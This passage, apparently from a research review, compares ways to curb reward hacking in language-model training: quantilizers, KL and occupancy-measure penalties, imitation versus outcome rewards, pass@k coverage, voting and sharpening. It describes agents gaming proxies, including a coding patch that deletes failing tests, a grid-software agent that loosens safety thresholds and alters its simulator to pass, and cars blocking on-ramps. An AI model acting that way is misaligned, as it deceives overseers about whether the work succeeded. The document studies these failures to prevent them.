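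Suppose a faulty reward ranks the exploit first, the novel patch second and the ordinary correct patch third, perhaps because it gives a bonus for fast test runs and deleted tests take no time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose the exploit 3% of the time, the novel patch 10% and the ordinary correct patch 87%. The size of the bonus would not change these percentages, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking. Under a KL penalty with a fixed weight, a large enough error in the reward can make the exploit nearly certain. But quantilizers are safe only while q is much larger than the exploit's probability under the base distribution, and at q = 0.0003 this one would choose the exploit every time.

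The bound also applies to one decision at a time. If a quantilizer makes two separate decisions with q = 0.01, a harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness, along with settings where ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which reward errors quantilization suits. If the proxy can overstate performance without limit but never understate it, a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. If the proxy can understate performance without limit but overstate it only by a fixed amount, either plain imitation or plain optimization has a better guarantee. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The exploit is the first kind of error, because the tests pass a program that is still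 broken.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, the designers wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball player scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three tasks. Against plain imitation, they won clearly in the hopping task with q = 0.01 but did somewhat worse in the other two. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that quantilizers prevent exploitation than that they improve on their demonstrators.

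### How far a policy can safely move

For language models, the classic evidence that distance from known behavior matters is the experiment described earlier, in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used models from the GPT-3 family, with a gold model of six billion parameters and proxies of three million to three billion. They wrote d for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and found that under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

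R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy reward model. This formula puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, after which the score falls. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

These models are old, but the same formula also fits results from direct alignment methods, which train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

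Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the policy's proxy score at any given distance from its starting point, but not its gold score. The gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, it supports limiting distance but not the idea that a KL penalty steers the policy toward better outputs within that limit. A developer who can occasionally check quality reliably might do as well by stopping training when quality peaks.

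A distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning reached its peak at a much larger KL distance than picking the best of many samples did.

How much distance is safe also depends on how much preference data the developers have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true improvement in a simplified model:

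improvement ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M human comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of those responses is expected to be at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Allowing more KL divergence than the policy needs to reach that quality gives it more freedom but no more information about how to use that freedom.

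Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K, the permitted divergence, close to log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to it. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling on improvement by about 39%. Their model treats the quality of each response as independent, so a comparison provides no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models do generalize. But the square-root-of-log pattern still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with real language models, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

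Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to much more capable agents. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully maximizes a reward based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designers have put an impractically large amount of information into the reward. Their example is a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do so much damage.

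They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when designers can convey very little about what they want, some combination of proxy reward and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than any policy chosen without information. The theorem shows that a right strength exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Correlated proxies and occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, went further toward specifying how strong the penalty should be. They start by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

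In one example, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated as long as everyone drives more or less like a person. When the self-driving cars are trained on average speed alone, they learn to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely. Average speed rises, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block an on-ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation was no evidence about what would happen if cars did.

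Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance with *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. For situation s and action a, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the policy is in s and takes a

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy by that standard. But the small differences accumulate, and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. An occupancy measure registers the change because the policy now spends its time in situations that the base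 policy rarely reaches.

Their theorem uses the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the average of μ/μ_base − 1 over the policy's own behavior. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, then

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. If the bracket is positive, the policy is certain to improve on the base policy. A given divergence lowers the bound more when the correlation is weaker.

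For the four patches, each repair is a single step, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each patch. The tests and the true reward differ only on the exploit, so their correlation under the base model is 0.9993. The table applies the theorem to three policies, each of which always writes the same patch. The last two columns show the change in the share of programs correctly repaired from the base model's 30.1%.

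| Policy | KL from base | χ² from base | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ordinary and correct | 1.20 | 2.3 | at least +0.67 | +0.70 |
| Always novel and correct | 6.91 | 999 | at least +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Always the exploit | 8.11 | 3,332 | at least −0.30 | −0.30 |

So a developer who knew the correlation could approve the novel policy without reading any patches, and would have no grounds to approve the exploit. This is the best result for the novel patch so far, but like the earlier cutoff, it depends on the invented probabilities. If the two rare patches were swapped, the guarantee for the novel policy would fall to −1.13, which is lower than any possible result.

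Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic, diabetes treatment, and three other environments. One was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. Another was an RLHF task with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The third was a small grid world where a robot earns proxy reward for watering tomatoes but also for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered. The researchers estimated occupancy ratios with a discriminator, much as GAIL does. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

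| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

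(In RLHF the policy gives one response per prompt, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same.)

All three penalties in the table prevented the collapse that happened without a penalty. For glucose, nearly all the improvement over the usual penalty came from comparing occupancy instead of actions. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato world. In RLHF, the gap between the two was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

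The table also shows that staying close to the base policy can limit improvement. For traffic, the chi-squared penalty closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. It closed 86% for glucose but only 11% for the pandemic. A policy that must stay near a poor starting point may have little room to improve, even when much better policies exist.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

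Two years later, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, identified several weaknesses in this method. It relies on one particular proxy, and its guarantee is weak if the true reward is the least favorable one that fits the known correlation. Its discriminator gets too little training, so it underestimates how unusual some behavior is, and the policy still visits situations that the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength by checking which setting earned the most true reward, which developers can't do when they don't know the true reward.

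Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against an imaginary adversary. For any policy, the adversary picks the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy, and the policy maximizes what it would earn under that reward. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, which leaves the policy with this objective:

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy. The main change is to subtract G² from the divergence, which reduces the penalty for movement that directly raises the proxy reward. For the patches, this improves the guarantee for always writing the ordinary correct patch from 0.67 to 0.696, very close to the actual 0.699. The guarantee for the novel patch stays at 0.15, because the correction is tiny compared with that patch's divergence of 999.

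On the same five environments, the new method had better worst-case scores than the old one and similar true rewards. The new method trains on the worst-case score, which partly explains that improvement. A fairer comparison used 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each level of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The new method had higher average reward and less variation across most levels. Training the old method's discriminator for longer also improved its worst-case scores and reduced its visits to unfamiliar situations, so some of its original weakness came from the implementation.

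Developers still have to supply the correlation r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure how good the proxy is, and the guarantee holds only if the true reward has the correlation that the developers assumed.

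## The case for judging results instead of resemblance

Researchers who would score only results think the small improvement in the pandemic simulator reflects a general problem, because a reference records only what people or earlier models already do. A model can also perform much worse than the reference when its abilities differ from those of whoever it copies.

### A robot that copies the wrong thing

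*Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on Arbital, examines a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, and he answers several objections to it. To show the system what a person would do in a machine's situation, the user can operate the machine by remote control while the system learns to predict the commands. If the user is bad at the task, as people often are when they steer a robot by hand, the system can copy a person helped by a simpler AI that handles the basic movements. To the objection that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem, he replies that the predictor can use a planning algorithm to work out which plan the person would choose.

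In return, the user gets a simple assurance that the copycat never does anything the user wouldn't do. That rules out most catastrophes, including an elaborate plot to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument relies on the same assurance.

But the assurance holds only if the copy is accurate, and machines and people are good at different things. Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

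The scores described earlier also favor the robot that always fails over the one that stacks slowly. Given equal numbers of human and robot attempts, an ideal discriminator classifies every attempt by the slow robot correctly, because no person takes ten seconds. When the robot always fails, the discriminator misclassifies 2.5% of attempts. GAIL would give a reward of about 0.05 for each collapse and zero for a slow success. The reverse KL divergence from the person is 3.0 for the robot that always fails and infinite for a robot that ever succeeds.

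Adding a reward for success does not necessarily help. Suppose the person does stack the blocks slowly once in a million attempts, so the divergence is finite. With a reward of 1 for stacking them and a KL penalty at β = 0.2, the best policy available to this robot succeeds about 0.3% of the time. At β = 0.05, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Adding the reward can work, but only if the penalty is light and the reference gives slow stacking some probability.

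Here the designers want something the person never does. Christiano responds by going back to maximizing a score, either for the outcome or for how well a human rater thinks the robot reproduced the intended behavior. He calls this sensible and the only response researchers really understood at the time. But he still wanted to repair direct imitation, because maximization has dangers too. His example shows that imitation can fail badly, but it doesn't show that rewarding results is safe.

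### Apprenticeship learning and the expert's quirks

One apparent way around the problem is to learn what the expert is trying to achieve instead of what the expert does. Abbeel and Ng proposed a method of this kind in 2004, called apprenticeship learning, and Christiano discusses it in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. The designers first choose some measurable features of behavior, such as the score in a video game or the number of stars collected. The method then alternates between two steps:

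1. A classifier looks for a weighted sum of the features that separates the expert from every policy found so far.
2. Reinforcement learning treats that weighted sum as a reward and trains a new policy to increase it.

Abbeel and Ng call the weighted sum a reward function, but Christiano points out that it works as a detector of the expert, much like GAIL's discriminator. If the true reward is some weighted sum of the same features, a policy that matches the expert's average on every feature gets the same reward as the expert. This guarantee is useful because it holds without anyone knowing the weights, but it also means the method can't do better than the expert. The policy also copies every quirk that the features can measure, whether or not the quirk helps.

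When the policy can't match the expert, it may do much worse. In Christiano's example, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent can't do. The classifier learns that anyone who collects a star is human. The agent then spends its time trying to get stars and may end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score some other way. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier relies on, stop collecting stars, and record new demonstrations.

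He disagrees with the common view that imitation can never scale past human ability. Experts can use AI systems when they demonstrate a task, so the level an imitator can reach rises as their tools improve. Imitation is still limited, because somebody has to produce a better result, with whatever tools, before an imitator can copy it. His main complaint, though, is that learning to imitate is often harder than reaching the goal by other means.

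### Move 37

AlphaGo is the best-known case of a machine doing better than its human examples. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, at Go by four games to one. Google estimated that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. According to Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo*, the move helped the program win the game and upended centuries of received wisdom. A score based on human typicality would have rated the move ten times rarer than the novel correct patch.

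AlphaGo contained a model of human play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They then trained a copy further by having it play earlier versions of itself, rewarding it only for winning. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. A third network learned to predict the winner from a given position.

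To choose a move, the program ran many simulated continuations of the game. At each position in a simulation, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to so far. Each evaluation combines the third network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. P is the probability the imitation network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

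Human typicality therefore affected which moves the program explored first. If a natural-looking move has P = 0.3 and a strange one has P = 0.0001, the natural move's bonus starts out 3,000 times larger. Once the search has tried the natural move 2,999 times and the strange one not at all, their bonuses are equal. As visits add up, the bonuses shrink and the choice comes to depend on Q. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low P.

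A KL penalty doesn't fade in this way. At β = 0.2, a move 3,000 times rarer than another needs a reward lead of 0.2 × ln(3,000), or 1.60, to become as likely. If the reward is the probability of winning, a lead can't exceed 1, so the rarer move would never become as likely, however long training continued.

Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaGo searched better with probabilities from the imitation network than with those from the stronger self-play network. They thought this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on the single best one. Resemblance to human play therefore helped guide the search, but it wasn't essential. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play, learned from self-play without any human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

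People also make rare, excellent moves. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his 78th move, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A model of ordinary human play can therefore underrate the best moves by people as well as those by machines.

Go is unusually well suited to judging results because its rules settle who won, and AlphaGo had no way to win by tampering with the board. The test suite in the patch example is less trustworthy. So although move 37 is good evidence that a reference can limit how well a system performs, it only weakly supports the idea that software engineers can safely do without one.

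### What a KL penalty can cost a language model

The drawback of a KL penalty is easiest to see in a small experiment by Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits, writing each step on a scratchpad. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on numbers one or two digits longer, rewarding only a correct final answer.

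The model's success depended on a few *critical tokens*, mostly where it had to handle an extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. Whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, its final answer was wrong too. Its certainty at these tokens was also lower than its average elsewhere, by 0.33 for N = 3 and 0.13 for N = 7, on a scale where 1 means complete certainty.

The usual penalty for departing from the original model applies at these tokens as it does at any other. Vassoyan and colleagues instead multiplied each token's penalty by the original model's certainty at that token, raised to some power. With a power of 10, for example, a certainty of 0.7 would cut the penalty to about 3% of its normal size. They tested this on a model that could add seven-digit numbers and had to learn to add eight-digit ones. The model did clearly better with the modified penalty than with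 the standard one. Under the standard penalty, it often found the right choice at critical tokens but later returned to roughly its original probabilities.

This change helps only if the original model is uncertain where it is wrong. The full penalty still applies where the model is confidently wrong, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. Uncertainty also doesn't indicate which departures are good. A coding model might be equally uncertain at the start of an inventive repair and at the start of an exploit, and the change would then reduce the penalty for both.

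DeepSeek (2025) reported similar evidence from training a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that performance in mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. One possible reason is that the rewards differ. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks mainly by rules that check the outcome, while for general tasks it used a reward model that graded responses against a rubric. A policy can exploit a reward model's scores more easily than a comparison with a known answer, so the penalty has more exploitation to prevent on general tasks.

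DeepSeek also found a fault in the estimator GRPO normally uses for the KL penalty. When the policy has made a token much less likely than the reference does, the estimator can push the token's probability back up with unbounded weight. The resulting noise can make training unstable. DeepSeek corrected the estimator and kept a KL term in its objective. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to staying close to a reference may therefore come from measuring that closeness incorrectly.

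Reports from 2026 differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) omits it to encourage exploration and keep the method simple, and cites other recent reasoning methods that reduce or remove it. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit it. *RAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, keeps the penalty even though it is also meant to widen exploration. Developers who drop the penalty usually still clip each update, which keeps the policy close to its most recent version. Clipping does not tie the policy to the base model, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

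### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Language models trained on results alone often don't go beyond their base models, even when an automatic check supplies the reward. This is the most serious objection to the view that the penalty holds a policy back and that training on results alone should let the policy go further.

Researchers usually study this question with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

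1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it measures coverage, or how many problems the model can solve within a reasonable number of attempts.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

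In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
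| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. A trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Because the answers are short numbers and the base model had many tries, it could have guessed some of them, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it had solved, and the trained model had done so for 23 of 25.

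Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. They tested ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning, against its base model on 3,404 questions, often allowing thousands of attempts at each. Both models solved 2,388 questions, only the trained model solved another 48, and only the base model solved another 175. If luck alone explained the differences, gains and losses would be about equal. All eight trained models in the study lost more questions than they gained, though the difference was small for the two with 14 billion parameters.

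### Separating the penalty from the samples

These results don't show that the KL penalty causes the loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues had removed the penalty in the experiment in the table above, and coverage still fell. When Wu and colleagues trained a model with DAPO, which normally omits the penalty, the model lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks.

A more general cause is that the policy learns only from answers that it samples itself. GRPO, for instance, draws a group of answers to the same problem and gives each an advantage that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

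advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the reward. All the rewards and their average are zero, so every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99.9% of groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer.

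Sampling also matters for problems the model can already solve. In the patch example, a group of eight patches from the base model has a 94% chance of including an ordinary correct patch and a 0.8% chance of including the novel one. Training will therefore usually reinforce the ordinary repair first. Once nearly every patch in a group passes, the rewards are equal again and the signal disappears, even if the policy has never tried the novel repair.

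Sampling affects whether a policy finds a rare solution, and the KL penalty affects whether the policy keeps it. The two effects can reinforce each other when GRPO adds the penalty to its loss. If every sampled answer fails, the penalty is the only term still changing the policy, and it moves the policy back toward the reference. That may explain why the addition model kept returning to its old choices at critical tokens.

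Yue and colleagues tested both factors. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. This is puzzling, because a penalty for leaving the base model might be expected to preserve its coverage. The result comes from one run at one penalty strength, and it could depend on how they estimated the penalty. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 answers improved coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model at large k.

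Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blame reverse KL more directly. Under a reverse KL penalty, the best policy gives no probability to an answer that the base model would never produce, however high its reward. They prove that adding a bonus for randomness doesn't change this. Their method, Rewards-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO, unrelated to the agent method of the same name above), replaces reverse KL with forward KL, which together with the randomness bonus allows such answers. It also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low, so the policy explores more widely where the base model does badly.

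The proof concerns answers with a probability of exactly zero. But Wu and colleagues note that a language model ordinarily gives every possible text some probability, however small. In practice, therefore, the base model limits what anyone is likely to sample.

The table shows Deng and colleagues' results for a model with seven billion parameters on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. "Hard" questions are those the base model failed to solve in 2,048 attempts.

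| pass@1024 | 2024, all | 2024, hard | 2025, all | 2025, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.7% | 0% | 64.6% | 0% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 74.4% | 25.0% | 65.7% | 16.6% |
| Forward KL only | 68.8% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 22.0% |
| Full RAPO | 80.9% | 35.0% | 71.4% | 47.9% |

RAPO exceeded the base model's coverage on both tests, but the evidence that reverse KL had been the obstacle is weaker. GRPO with reverse KL also solved some of the hard questions, and forward KL alone did worse than the base model on the 2024 test. There are at most six hard questions from 2024 and ten from 2025, so a single question changes these percentages a lot. Deng and colleagues also chose the hard questions in a way that guarantees the base model a score of zero on them. A question that the base model solves once in 5,000 attempts on average has a 66% chance of counting as hard, yet the same model would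 have about a 19% chance of solving it in a new set of 1,024 attempts.

RAPO also adds the bonus for randomness and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Deng and colleagues did not include a run without any penalty, and they acknowledge that RAPO's advantage shrinks when the model gets only a few attempts.

Cai and colleagues worked on the samples instead. Their method repeats three steps:

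1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A stronger model writes worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what the model can do, and the model trains on them briefly.
3. Ordinary GRPO then trains the model on problems of suitable difficulty, with a reward for correct answers.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' across five models and three mathematics tests, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The limits that Yue and colleagues observed therefore depend heavily on whether a correct answer ever appears among the samples, and are not a general property of training on results. But Cai and colleagues used a small amount of imitation to get past them, first training the model to reproduce a teacher's solutions. This fits Wu and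 colleagues' finding that one base model, when trained on written solutions instead of with DAPO, lost no coverage overall on any of the six benchmarks, although DAPO was often more accurate on a single attempt.

### Finding a good answer and recognizing it

A high pass@k shows that a model's output includes good answers, but not that the model can identify them. If AlphaGo's model of human play gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 moves drawn from that model would have a 63% chance of including it. By the standard of pass@10,000, the move was already within the range of human play, and AlphaGo's achievement was identifying it as a winning move.

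The same distinction matters for language models. The base model's wider coverage is valuable when a program can easily check thousands of answers, but most users see one answer and can't easily check it. Wu and colleagues tested a ProRL model and its base model on a set of hard graph-coloring problems. Both could solve every problem within 2,048 attempts, but on a single attempt the base model solved 12% and the ProRL model 96%.

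## The case for treating resemblance as evidence of quality

For most tasks, no program can check thousands of answers and pick out a good one. Supporters of the third view think agreement among the answers can help identify good ones. There are usually many ways to get something wrong and few ways to get it right, so correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If so, a typical answer is more likely to be good, and its typicality can serve as evidence of quality when nobody can check the answer directly.

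### When a vote finds the right answer

Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability 0.6. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for an odd number of voters N, each right with probability p:

P(majority correct) = the sum of C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ over every k from (N + 1)/2 to N

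C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, the formula gives about a 2% chance of a correct majority. Adding voters lowers that chance, to less than one in a billion with 1,001 voters.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which helps the vote. If errors spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, the correct answer gets the most votes more than 99% of the time even when each voter is right only 20% of the time. So a vote can work when most voters are wrong, provided that

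ρ(correct answer) > ρ(b) for every wrong answer b

where ρ adds up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching an answer. This is the condition under which typicality tracks quality, and it has to hold for the particular question. A model might be right 60% of the time because it always answers 60% of questions correctly and always makes the same mistake on each of the others. A vote among 101 of its answers would also be right 60% of the time.

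In the patch example, all ordinary wrong patches counted as one behavior with a probability of 69.9%. If they all make the same edit, that edit wins nearly every vote. But if they are split equally among ten different edits, each edit has a probability of about 7%, and a vote among 101 patches picks a correct repair more than 99.9% of the time. If patches are grouped by what the repaired program does, votes for the novel patch count together with those for the ordinary correct one, so the vote doesn't penalize an unusual method that leads to a common answer.

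Real models often repeat the same errors across samples. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so in the other 57% no method of choosing among them could have helped.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

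Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a pure imitator could benefit from scattered errors. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were not given a board, the rules or anyone's rating.

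The researchers then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most probable choices. A temperature of τ raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 the model samples from the distribution it learned, and near τ = 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays like an average of the people it learned from. Such an average provably can't outperform the best of them if each person contributes equally in every position. At a temperature near zero, the imitator plays the move that would win a vote among them. At 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

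Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 made the model trained on the weakest players match a strong chess engine's first choice on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. These results fit the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly and blunder in different places, so choosing their most common move removes the blunders.

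The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its data was less varied, and they found that moves in common positions did differ less from player to player. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1500 may share the misunderstandings that keep them from reaching 2000. The researchers also say their result shows that a model can remove errors, and is no evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts. For example, a vote among human Go players would not have chosen AlphaGo's move 37.

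### Sharpening a base model

Lowering the temperature sharpens a model's choices one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpened whole responses by sampling each in proportion to

ρ(response)^α

with α greater than 1. The two methods can prefer different things. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with a probability of 0.45, while another leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.275 each. At a temperature of 1/2, the model takes the second opening 60% of the time, because 0.55² is larger than 0.45². With α = 2, sharpening whole responses takes the first opening 57% of the time, because 0.45² is larger than 2 × 0.275². Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a step can look promising but have no good continuation.

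Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so they used a sampler that improves a response gradually:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler keeps or rejects the new version at random, with better odds of keeping it the more probable it is under the base model.
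4. After ten such attempts, the model goes on to the next block.

This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training, answer key or reward. The table compares the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on one attempt with the share solved by a version trained with GRPO on mathematics problems.

| | Base model | Low temperature | Sharpened, α = 4 | Trained with GRPO |
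|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

These are large gains for a method that uses only the model's own probabilities. However, low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the gain in mathematics and programming, and the programming comparison gives sharpening an unfair advantage because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

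Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that sharpening gives the same distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is β(α − 1) log ρ. This reward is for typicality, and the penalty keeps the policy from always producing the single most probable response.

In the patch example, the outcome again depends on whether the errors scatter. With α = 4, if all the ordinary wrong patches make the same edit, that edit's share rises from 70% to 97%. If they make ten different edits, the ordinary correct patch's share rises from 30% to 97% instead. Even then, the novel correct patch's share falls from one in a thousand to about one in eight billion. Unlike a vote on answers, sharpening whole responses severely penalizes unusual methods.

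In later experiments, sharpening helped mostly where the base model already did well. Talwar and colleagues showed that existing samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and that keeping the most probable of several partial responses reproduces most of their gains. Models trained to match the distribution more faithfully outperformed low-temperature sampling only if they already suited the task.

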